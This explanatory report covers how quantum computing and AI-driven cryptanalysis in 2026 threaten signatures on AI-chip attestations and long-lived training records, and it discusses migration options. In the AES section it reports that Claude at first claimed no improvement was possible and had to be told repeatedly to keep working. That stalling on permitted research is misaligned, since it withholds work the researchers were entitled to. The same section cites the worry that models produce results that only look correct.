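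*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) replaces the usual surface code with low-density parity-check codes, which fit more logical qubits into the same hardware but need connections between distant qubits. In his blog post *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson called the work serious and the claim plausible, but said he hadn't verified the details. The figures depend heavily on the type of machine. *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that with trapped ions, which make fewer errors but run about a thousand times slower, a million qubits would need up to three months to break RSA-2048.

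*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) comes from Alice & Bob, a French company that makes cat-qubit hardware. A cat qubit stores information in photons held in an oscillator, which suppresses one type of error, the bit flip. Its estimate of 22,593 qubits assumes no bit flips. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* describes this as a qubit going 100 years without a bit flip, whereas the company has reported an average of 44 minutes. If bit flips occurred about once an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports an even lower estimate of 10,000 qubits from the Californian company Oratomic.

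### Circuits found by AI

Gidney's 2025 method saves qubits by storing the remainders of huge numbers modulo about 20,000 small primes, rather than the numbers in full. Remainders can identify a number. For example, 23 is the only positive whole number below 35 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. The method uses more gates than the 2019 estimate, 6.4 billion Toffolis against 2.7 billion.

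In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, a preprint dated 22 November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the number of Toffoli gates needed to factor an RSA-2048 modulus to about 0.98 billion, using 2,433 logical qubits. They credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with the main improvements. The largest saving came from looking up each table of values once for as many as 24 primes, whereas Gidney's circuit repeats the lookup for every prime. Under a stricter counting method, the circuit needs 2,485 qubits to use fewer than a billion Toffoli gates.

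AI-generated designs of this size are difficult to check because nobody can run them. The new circuits also save space by using registers that overflow with a probability of around 10^−10, which random tests would almost never detect. Li and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the overflow risk and used two separate programs to check six representative circuits on every prime. They published the compiler and the checking programs, so other researchers can test the result without trusting the AI that found it. They did not publish the software that ran the search.

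The saving is in logical operations, and a real machine may benefit less. The circuits with the most sharing use nearly ninety simpler two-qubit operations for each Toffoli gate, compared with thirteen in the smallest circuit. The resources these operations require depend on the layout of the hardware, which the preprint doesn't model.

Other AI companies published related work that autumn. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes eight design tasks on which Claude improved on the best published circuits, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind's agents worked mainly on simulations for chemistry and fusion, but CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs* also lists a 2.57-fold improvement to one implementation of Grover's search. Even if the same improvement applied to SHA-256, a preimage search of 10^22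 years would still take about 4 × 10^21 years.

These papers lowered the estimated size of the quantum computer needed for an attack, without any new hardware. An archive that tracks only announcements of new quantum computers would miss these reductions, as well as any better circuit that a company or intelligence service has found and kept secret.

### Elliptic curves will probably fail first

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers, so a quantum computer needs fewer operations to break them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a Google paper from March 2026, gives two circuits for a 256-bit curve. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The 1,200-qubit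 circuit needs half the logical qubits and about a tenth of the gates of the November circuit for RSA-2048.

A low qubit count can be misleading without the gate count. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) reduced the number of logical qubits in an earlier design from 2,124 to 1,333. By the paper's formula, however, a single modular inversion, which the algorithm repeats many times, takes about 107 million Toffoli gates, more than Google's entire circuit uses.

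The H100's 384-bit curve is harder to break than a 256-bit one. If the number of qubits grows in proportion to key length and the number of gates grows with its cube, Google's smaller circuit would need about 1,700 to 1,800 logical qubits and 300 million gates for the 384-bit curve. These rough extrapolations are still well below the figures for RSA-2048. Estonia's emergency switch from RSA to the curve P-384 in 2017 fixed a flaw in its cards but also made them an easier target for a future quantum computer.

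Alice & Bob estimate that 29,588 cat qubits could break a 256-bit key in 61.8 minutes. UA.News notes that this is too slow to intercept a Bitcoin payment, because the network adds a block about every ten minutes. An attacker forging AI chip attestations would have much longer, because a chip's public key stays in its certificate for years. After doing the calculation once, the attacker could forge as many signatures as they like.

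At an hour per key, breaking the keys of all 20,000 chips in the example run would take about 833 days. An attacker would probably start with the manufacturer's root key, since this one key could certify any number of invented chips. An auditor who had archived the original 20,000 certificates with trusted time stamps could reject certificates for invented chips. To forge a report from one of the original chips, the attacker would still need that chip's own key.

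### How far the hardware has come

When Google published Gidney's 2025 estimate, it said existing quantum computers with suitable error rates had roughly 100 to 1,000 qubits. In October 2026, Anthropic gave the range as hundreds to thousands. The largest array, at the California Institute of Technology, holds 6,100 atoms in place with lasers.

The array's 6,100 atoms do not put it more than a quarter of the way to Alice & Bob's 22,593 qubits, because the array cannot run Shor's algorithm, its atoms are a different type of qubit, and holding a qubit is much easier than correcting its errors through hundreds of millions of operations. Progress on the theory is easier to verify than progress on the machines. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attack on RSA-2048 in a language that lets a computer check proofs, but the attack's success rate of at least 99 percent applies only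 if the quantum run is correct.

None of this gives a date. Ten years is a reasonable figure for planning, provided that the plan also survives a shorter one.

### Government deadlines

A US executive order and a White House budget office memo, both from June 2026, call for post-quantum signatures on the federal government's high-value systems by the end of 2031. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a migration plan by 2028, migrate their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The EU's roadmap sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for high-risk uses.

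The earliest date is 1 January 2027, from which newly purchased equipment for US national security systems is generally supposed to support CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms. Otto (2026) reported on 2 December, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, that the agency had urged operators to speed up ahead of this date. The list requires ML-DSA-87 for signatures at every level of classification, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. It also allows the hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS for signing firmware.

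The NSA (2026) gives several reasons for hurrying. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, AI companies have reported discoveries that affect some systems in use, and firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition." A buyer who ignores the last point may have to replace the hardware. The agency did not claim that an attack was close, and in a joint statement the same day, described in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, it and two other US bodies said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography.

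These rules are meant for government systems and, in the British case, large organisations. They don't bind a Chinese laboratory, and they affect an American one mostly through what its suppliers decide to build. A treaty on AI training would need its own purchasing deadline, which matters more for chips than the deadline for finishing migration.

### Mosca's inequality for secrets and for signatures

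The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is already late. Let L be the number of years that data must stay secret, M the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and Q the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. The data are in danger if

L + M > Q.

With L = 20, M = 8 and Q = 10, the left side is 28, so the test fails by 18 years. A checkpoint that the prover encrypts and sends over a network in 2026 should stay secret until 2046, but anyone who copied the traffic can read it from 2036. A checkpoint sent in 2034, just before the migration ends, should stay secret until 2054 but is exposed for the last 18 of those 20 years. Under these assumptions, only data that lose their value within two years are safe throughout the migration.

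A signature with a trusted time stamp follows a different rule, because its keepers can add protection later. Let R be the number of years until they cover the record with a time stamp that a quantum computer can't forge. The record is in danger only if

R ≥ Q.

If renewal takes the full eight years, it happens in 2034, two years before the machine arrives, and the signature can still be trusted. The test no longer depends on L, the time the record must last, so a record that must last a century passes if one that must last twenty years does, although its keepers will have to renew it again whenever a later algorithm weakens.

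The two-year margin is thin. If the machine arrives in seven years instead of ten, renewal in 2034 comes a year too late.

The archive does not need eight years to migrate, because the slow part of migration is replacing chips. It can put all its records into one hash tree and get a timestamp with a hash-based signature as soon as it finds an authority that both sides accept. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5 percent chance that someone secretly completes a quantum computer capable of the attack. An archive that waits eight years then has a 34 percent risk of acting too late, compared with 5 percent for one that acts within a year.

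### When "harvest now, forge later" is a real threat

The phrase "harvest now, forge later" is modeled on the better-known "harvest now, decrypt later". An attacker who wants to decrypt a message in 2040 must have copied it when it was sent, but one who wants to forge a signature needs only the public key, which will still be in any surviving certificate. Old reports can help the attacker make a forgery convincing, but they don't have to be collected in 2026.

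If both states hold a time-stamped list of all 1.8 million reports from the example run, a report forged in 2040 will not be on it.

Undated records are at risk once someone can break the key while a dispute that the records could settle is still open. The prover could then also disown a genuine report by pointing out that its rival owns a quantum computer.

An attacker who calculates the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can sign altered firmware that makes chips still in service report too few operations. The altered firmware's hash would not match the signed list of reference values, so the attacker would also need to forge that list or persuade the verifier to accept a new one. If the manufacturer signs both the firmware and the list with elliptic curves, forging the list requires calculating one more key.

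### What can change in a chip after its sale

"The key in the chip" can refer to several things, and only some of them are permanent.

| Part | Can it change after sale? | What goes wrong if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the fuses | No | If it is an elliptic-curve key, an attacker can calculate it from the certificate; if it is only a random number, nothing |
| Boot code in read-only memory | Generally not | An attacker who forges the maker's signature can load altered firmware |
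| Keys that the firmware derives or stores | Yes, with an update | An attacker can forge reports under the old keys |
| The maker's certificates | Yes, without touching the chip | An attacker can certify chips that don't exist |

A random string of 256 or 512 bits stored in a chip's fuses isn't tied to a particular algorithm. Code can hash it to produce the starting value for an elliptic-curve key or an ML-DSA key. If a chip works this way, the obstacle to switching algorithms is the boot code, which determines what kind of key to derive and how to check the firmware. Boot code is part of the silicon, so a mistake in it remains for the life of the chip.

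Reissuing certificates is the easiest step for the manufacturer. It could use its factory records to re-sign the existing public keys of all its chips with a post-quantum algorithm. That would prevent anyone from forging certificates for chips that don't exist, but each real chip would still have an elliptic-curve private key that an attacker with a quantum computer could calculate.

Firmware updates must work within the security processor's existing memory and processing power. With ML-DSA-87, the keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates take about 36 kilobytes, compared with less than one kilobyte for P-384. The NSA therefore tells buyers to check that equipment has spare processing power and memory for future algorithms.

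### Support in specifications and products

Post-quantum algorithms have reached the specifications faster than the chips. TPM 2.0 is the standard for the small security chips in most PCs and servers. Version 1.85 of its specification adds ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but most TPMs already soldered to servers will keep signing with RSA or elliptic curves. In 2022, Infineon began selling a TPM that checks its own firmware updates with the hash-based scheme XMSS, although the chip's attestations still use the older algorithms.

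The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages a verifier uses to request certificates and measurements from a component such as an H100. Version 1.4, from 2025, supports the post-quantum algorithms ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM, but it does not help a chip that has no key for making post-quantum signatures.

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust, begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, that manufacturers can build into their processors. The first version gives each device an elliptic-curve identity on P-384, although it can check firmware with LMS signatures. The second version adds circuits for ML-DSA-87 and gives each device two identities, one P-384 and one ML-DSA-87, both derived from a random secret in the device's fuses. It can also require two signatures on firmware, one of them post-quantum. The second version is close to what a long-lived verification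 system needs.

NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022 and its successor, Blackwell, in March 2024. NIST published the final ML-DSA standard in August 2024, so neither could have been designed around it. NVIDIA could add ML-DSA to the firmware of either generation, but this would not change the identity fused into an H100. For newer accelerators, "quantum-safe" on a data sheet may refer to only one of the device identity, the firmware check in the boot code and the certificate chain, so a buyer should ask about each.

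### Can a fused key migrate?

The elliptic-curve key fused into an H100 can't be changed into an ML-DSA key, so in that literal sense fused keys can't migrate. But a verifier in 2040 can use a new key if it is reliably linked to the same chip, and the old key can establish that link while it is still secure.

1. The manufacturer releases firmware that supports a post-quantum algorithm.
2. The chip generates a new key pair from a secret that never leaves it.
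3. The verifier sends a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and its new public key with the old key, and signs them again with the new key to show that it has the private half.
4. The parties enter the result in an append-only log, which allows one new key per chip, and have it time-stamped under a hash-based signature.

An auditor in 2046 can then trust the new key even if anyone can forge signatures from the old one, since the time stamp shows that the endorsement was made before forgery was possible. For 20,000 chips this takes a few hours, and most of the work is automated. The difficult part is getting the manufacturer to write and test the firmware.

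This procedure doesn't help if someone has already stolen a chip's old key. The thief, who may be the prover, could use it to register a new key of their own. The limit of one new key per chip would expose the fraud only if the real chip also tried to register.

Old boot code is a harder problem. Once the manufacturer's signing key is breakable, someone with access to the machine could load altered firmware and try to use the new key. The H100 partly defends against this by mixing a hash of the firmware into the attestation key, so altered firmware gets a different key. A post-quantum key would need the same protection, enforced by code that the attacker can't replace. Legitimate updates would also change the key, so each would need a new endorsement.

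Endorsing only an ML-DSA key would be unwise. Two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though according to MeriTalk the attack falls far short of breaking the standard as used today. A chip with enough memory could register a hash-based key at the same time.

If the manufacturer won't cooperate, the parties can put a separate signing module in each server, or 2,500 for the example run. The module would receive each chip's report and add a post-quantum signature. It could use algorithms and keys that both states had chosen, and inspectors could replace it without touching the GPUs. But once the chip's own signature can be forged, the module can only confirm that a report arrived through a certain cable, so seals and inspections would have to show that the right chip was at the other end.

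The simplest reply to the quantum threat is that AI chips don't stay in service long. If companies replace them after five years, the chips of 2026 will be gone by 2031, and someone with a quantum computer in 2036 could attack only their archived reports, which time stamps can protect. Replacement works as a defense if buyers stop purchasing chips with quantum-vulnerable keys early enough. If a quantum computer arrives in 2036, the last safe year to buy them is 2031 for a service life of five years and 2028 for eight. A laboratory that kept buying them until the British deadline of 2035 would still have chips in service in 2040 whose reports anyone with a quantum computer could forge.

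A retired chip can compute as fast as before, even if its key has been broken, so a second owner could train models on it for years. The verifier should therefore keep the chip in its inventory until someone has seen it destroyed.

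## Cryptanalysis by AI systems in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI models designed quantum circuits that reduced the computing resources needed for a known attack on RSA. AI models also found new attacks that year. One led to the withdrawal of a signature scheme that NIST was considering, and another raised doubts about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. None of these results lets anyone forge signatures under any scheme in use today. They still matter for records that someone must vouch for until 2046, because experts had studied both targets for years without finding the new attacks.

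### A symmetry in HAWK

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model then available only to selected users, had found a faster way to calculate HAWK private keys. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST kept in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had come through two rounds and two years of expert review. Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

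HAWK starts from the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The public key describes a disguised version of this grid, and the private key gives the alignment between the two. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, an attacker without the private key has to find this alignment in 1,024 dimensions.

A symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, moves the lattice onto itself without changing any distances. Turning the lattice upside down is an obvious example and doesn't help an attacker. Fourteen months earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a less obvious symmetry could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size, which would halve the number of bits of security. They thought it plausible that no more easy ones existed, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Pulles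 was one of HAWK's designers. In 2024, another team had found a symmetry that broke the assumption behind HAWK's original security argument, and the designers had amended the assumption to exclude it.

HAWK stores coordinates as the coefficients of polynomials, and Mythos's symmetry replaces X with −X. For example, 3 + 2X + 5X² + 4X³ becomes 3 − 2X + 5X² − 4X³. Half the coefficients stay the same and half change sign, so an attacker can split the space into two smaller ones. The symmetry is easy to see on the plain grid but hard to work out on the disguised grid. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) explains how to do it.

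1. From the public key, the attacker builds a second lattice with n dimensions, where n is 512 for HAWK-512. One of its shortest vectors encodes the symmetry.
2. This lattice is a disguised grid too, with a spacing of 1 in n/2 + 1 directions and √2 in the others. A method by Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, finds its shortest vectors by solving many smaller shortest-vector problems in n/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for HAWK-512.
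3. With the symmetry in hand, the attacker uses van Gent and Pulles's method to calculate the private key.

The time needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The new attack solves problems with roughly half as many dimensions as earlier attacks had to, which greatly reduces the exponent.

| Version | Cost before | Cost after | NIST's minimum for the intended category |
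|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a challenge for attackers) | 2^64 | 2^38 | – |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates | 2^143 gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates | 2^272 gates |

Breaking HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024 would still take far too much computation to be practical. But HAWK-512 now falls short of NIST's minimum by a factor of about 34 billion, and HAWK-1024 would no longer qualify even for category 3. The designers could have restored the margin by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was small and fast. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, and they confirmed it and withdrew the scheme before the end of July.

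Anyone can check this result by generating a HAWK-256 key and running Straznickas and Weis's program, which recovers the key in a few hours on a single server. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that he is worried because the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The tools had already been published, as had the theorem that broke SIKE, and the person supervising Mythos was not a lattice expert. One of the AI agents working on the problem had dismissed the idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. A better-informed human team could probably have found the attack in 2025. An intelligence service could have found it too, and would have had no reason to tell NIST.

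The attack does not apply to Falcon, and Straznickas and Weis list other polynomial rings on which it would not work against a scheme like HAWK.

### AES and the less-studied algorithms

In Anthropic's other main result in July, Mythos improved the best attack on a seven-round version of AES-128. AES is the cipher a prover would most likely use to encrypt stored checkpoints. The full AES-128 encrypts each 16-byte block in ten rounds, but researchers measure their progress on versions with fewer rounds, as they do with SHA-1.

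The attack works from both ends of the cipher and looks for a match in the middle, using a huge table of precomputed values. At one stage, the older method had to try 256 guesses and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 guesses. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, so the overall gain is a factor of 200 to 800.

Green calls this a modest improvement on work from 2013. The attack still takes 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choice. Encrypting that much data at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. FAEST, one of the eight candidates left in NIST's signature round, also relies on AES, but its public key gives an attacker only a block or two of encrypted data, so this kind of attack doesn't apply to it.

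The AES result was harder to check than to find. Claude at first replied that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher had to tell it several times to keep looking for something worth publishing. It then found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. They couldn't test the attack by running it, because it takes 2^89 operations. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, since models are better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

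Anthropic also described preliminary results against less prominent algorithms. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos's version needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also made small gains, less than tenfold, against SHA-1 and Poseidon, the hash function in the zero-knowledge blueprint for AI training. Anthropic reported no progress against SHA-256 or SHA-3.

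Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that language models will soon find. This is a good reason to keep unusual algorithms, even standardized ones, out of monitoring equipment. For example, far fewer people have tried to break ciphers for small sensors than have tried to break AES, even though those ciphers may look ideal for a sealed logging device.

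### RSA-896

In September Weis, who had worked on the HAWK attack, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public challenge. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* reports that Claude helped him adapt an open-source factoring program, CADO-NFS, to run on GPUs. The calculation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, or about 30 GPU-years in total. Weis said the underlying method was not significantly faster than before.

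If the 20,000 chips in the example run were as fast as his, they could do the same work in about 13 hours. By the usual formula for this method, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work, or 16 days on those chips, and a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much, or some 50 million years.

Weis pointed out that anyone with a large data centre is increasingly able to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. Archives should treat old signatures made with keys of that size as close to forgeable. The test-ban network's early records were signed with 1,024-bit DSA keys, which are somewhat harder to break, but probably not by enough to protect a record for decades.

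### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including versions of the MLWE problem behind ML-DSA. Until then, the extra structure had not seemed to help attackers. In June the cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, quoted the designers of Kyber, from which NIST derived ML-KEM, as saying that the best known attacks did not use this structure. The designers' security estimates for Kyber depended on that.

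The best source for the size of the threat is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers who are independent of Anthropic. Several of them had seen the papers two weeks earlier. They describe the running time in terms of two numbers. A module lattice, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, combines k polynomials with n coefficients each. The number k is called the rank, and n is the degree of the ring. Leaving out minor factors, the algorithm takes

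n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k is fixed, this becomes n^(O(log n)), which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial.

With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²). When n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, log n rises from 10 to 11, so the exponent rises from 100 to 121. For an exponential attack, the exponent would double. A quasi-polynomial attack is therefore always faster once n is large enough.

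The notation O(log n) omits a constant, which is large in this case. For n = 256, the logarithm is 8 and the formula without the constant gives 2^64, which would be alarming. CIRG estimates that the attack would actually take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the two standards and under assumptions that favour the attacker. The exponent must then be at least about 16 times (log n)², because 16 × 64 = 1,024.

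The table below compares the two kinds of growth for a fixed k. It assumes for illustration that the constant is exactly 16 and that older attacks take 2^(0.56n) operations, which matches NIST's minimum of 2^143 at n = 256.

| n | Older, exponential attack | New, quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^143 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^573 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,294 | 2^2,304 |
| 16,384 | 2^9,175 | 2^3,136 |

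In this example, the new attack becomes as efficient as the old one at n = 4,096, where both require an impractical amount of computation. In reality, this would happen at a larger n, because the true constant is larger than 16.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA stay in the first row because every version has n = 256. Their stronger versions use a larger k, which makes the new attack even slower because k appears in the exponent. FN-DSA, the planned standard derived from Falcon, increases n from 512 to 1,024. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Ryan, a cryptographer at the security company Trail of Bits, explains that these sizes are also much too small for the attack.

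Some press reports mistook operations for qubits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says that the attack needs at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. CIRG was counting operations, and a single qubit can take part in any number of them. At a billion operations a second, 2^1000 operations would take about 3 × 10^284 years. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says the attack would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, which greatly understates the time.

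The algorithm is easier to check than most results of this kind. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. This makes a hidden error like the one that invalidated Chen's lattice algorithm in 2024 much less likely. People still have to check that the Lean theorem matches the paper's claim, as Green warned in July about machine-checked proofs in general. Lean also can't show how much computation a better version of the attack might need, which is what an archive's keeper most wants to know.

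CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, and says the key question is whether those improvements would make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic tried to extend the attack to deployed systems and failed. This is somewhat reassuring, but one company made the attempt over weeks or months.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), a preprint released the same month by other researchers, concerns a related problem about hidden symmetries that cryptographers have long connected with lattices. Its method applies when a number called the modulus has only small prime factors.

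CIRG says Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind them. But unstructured schemes need much larger keys than structured ones.

### Attacks without a quantum computer

A footnote in CIRG's statement mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that run in "slightly subexponential" time and use "OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis." These could matter sooner than quantum attacks because they don't need a quantum computer.

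The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which someone must set n switches on or off to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Better methods reduce this to 2^(cn) for some c below 1, and the hypothesis is that c cannot be made arbitrarily close to zero. Many estimates in computer science depend on this assumption.

CIRG treats the refutation as established but names no paper for it or for the attacks. One preprint from October fits the description of the attacks, though it may not be the work CIRG meant. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives an algorithm for lattices like those of ML-KEM, with an expected running time of

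2^((1/2 + o(1)) · n / ln ln n),

where n now stands for the total number of dimensions and o(1) for a term that vanishes as n grows. For ML-KEM-512, n is 512 and ln ln n is about 1.83. Ignoring the o(1) term, the result is about 2^140, close to NIST's minimum for category 1, but this means little because the ignored term could be large at this size. The algorithm also needs about as much memory as time, and nobody could build a memory with 2^140 entries.

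The divisor ln ln n grows so slowly that n would have to rise from 512 to about 8 × 10^16 to double it from 1.83 to 3.66. An attack with this formula is barely better than an exponential one at any size people might use. The result matters mainly because designers had assumed that no such attack existed.

### The RSA rumour

Although none of the November papers was about RSA, many people believed for several days that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, largely because those who knew otherwise had said so little.

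Anthropic gave the draft papers to several cryptographers on 16 November and also shared them with the US government. NPR reports that more researchers heard about the result around the time of a lattice workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that month. Vague rumours had begun on social media by then. Khaama Press' *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption* cites an analyst at Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency company, who traces them to about 15 November. The rumours at first concerned the cryptography behind digital currencies, and only later RSA.

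On 27 November Aaronson wrote that the AI labs would soon release "a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis." He added that it would not immediately endanger systems in use. The next day the Guardian quoted him as saying he didn't know the details, or even whether the result broke something or proved something secure.

On Sunday Weis linked to CIRG's new website, which still listed the group's first statement as forthcoming. He explained that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that, hours later, an organiser of the MIT workshop changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". The change made people more suspicious. A post claimed that a lab had cracked RSA-2048, and Elon Musk then replied that he had heard the same from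 several people.

On Monday Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were reviewing the claim. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had the paper and that it had nothing to do with RSA. That evening Anthropic published all four papers, and CIRG published its assessment.

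Kobeissi posted a SHA-3 hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had seen the paper. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), someone else posted a title with the same hash less than an hour later and credited Google's AI model Gemini with help. SHA-3 worked as intended and the commitment was binding, but it was not hiding because Kobeissi had added no random salt, which let anyone hash a guess and compare.

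From 16 November, anyone with the draft could have ruled out a break of RSA. The German agency was still investigating a possible break two weeks later, so it had apparently not been told enough to dismiss the claim. A government outside the United States that kept RSA-signed records would have had the same problem, and a rival of the United States would have been especially reluctant to rely on an American company's assurances.

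### Competing interpretations

Anthropic described the July attacks as cryptography research working as intended. That is hard to dispute for HAWK, because NIST reviews schemes to find such flaws before anyone depends on them. It is less reassuring for ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 and chip designers are now building into hardware. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that trust in cryptography can come only from letting people with the best AI models try to break it.

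Others see the November papers mainly as a warning about structured lattices. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in these lattices, although it still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms. Aaronson told NPR that cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility". Steven Murdoch of University College London told the Straits Times that lattice schemes would have no obvious replacement if they proved insecure. His concern is fair for encryption but too pessimistic for signatures, because NIST has already standardised the hash-based SLH-DSA.

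Justin Drake, a researcher on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said the papers vindicated Ethereum's and Bitcoin's plans to rely only on hash functions, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The argument is stronger for training records than for most other uses. An archive already depends on hashes to identify its files, so hash-based signatures add almost no new assumptions, and their larger size matters little because they are still small compared with the checkpoints. But hash functions are not known to provide public-key encryption, so a prover that sends checkpoints over a network still needs something like ML-KEM. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin asked for new building blocks for systems that compute on encrypted data.

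The sharpest criticism was about how the news came out. Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the head of a cryptocurrency company called the affair a nothingburger, while experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused panic in boardrooms.

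Kobeissi has a point, because once the rumour about RSA had spread, Anthropic could have denied it in one sentence without revealing the result. But experts had two weeks with the draft, so an independent assessment was ready on the day of publication, which was not the case for Chen's algorithm. And if a company denies every false rumour about its unpublished attacks, people will take its silence about the next one as a sign that the rumour is true.

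NIST had made no statement by 1 December, and Ryan expected the implications to take weeks or months to work out. In *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, Chowdhary (2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others had joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. Their position is consistent with CIRG's, since a quantum computer would need far fewer operations to break RSA or elliptic curves than to break ML-DSA with the new attack.

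### How long will a scheme last now?

One rule of thumb gives an algorithm that has survived t years a t / (t + s) chance of lasting s more. This assumes that people will attack it about as hard in the future as they did in the past. AI models make this assumption doubtful. HAWK withstood two years of expert review and then failed after 60 hours of work by a model.

One way to adjust the rule is to count effort instead of years. Suppose that from 2026 cryptographers and their AI models put in ten times as much effort each year as before. The next 20 years then count as 200, and the chance that the lattice problem from 2005 behind ML-DSA lasts until 2046 falls from 21/41 (51 percent) to 21/221 (just under 10 percent). The factor of ten is a guess and the rule is crude, so the exact figures are a poor basis for planning, though the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

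By the same reasoning, confidence can also recover faster. If the lattice problem survives five years of tenfold effort, it will have withstood the equivalent of 71 years of effort by 2031, and its chance of lasting the remaining 15 years will have risen to 71/221, or 32 percent. If it survives until 2036, the chance will be 55 percent. A scheme designed in 2030 could build up in a few years the kind of record that took RSA decades.

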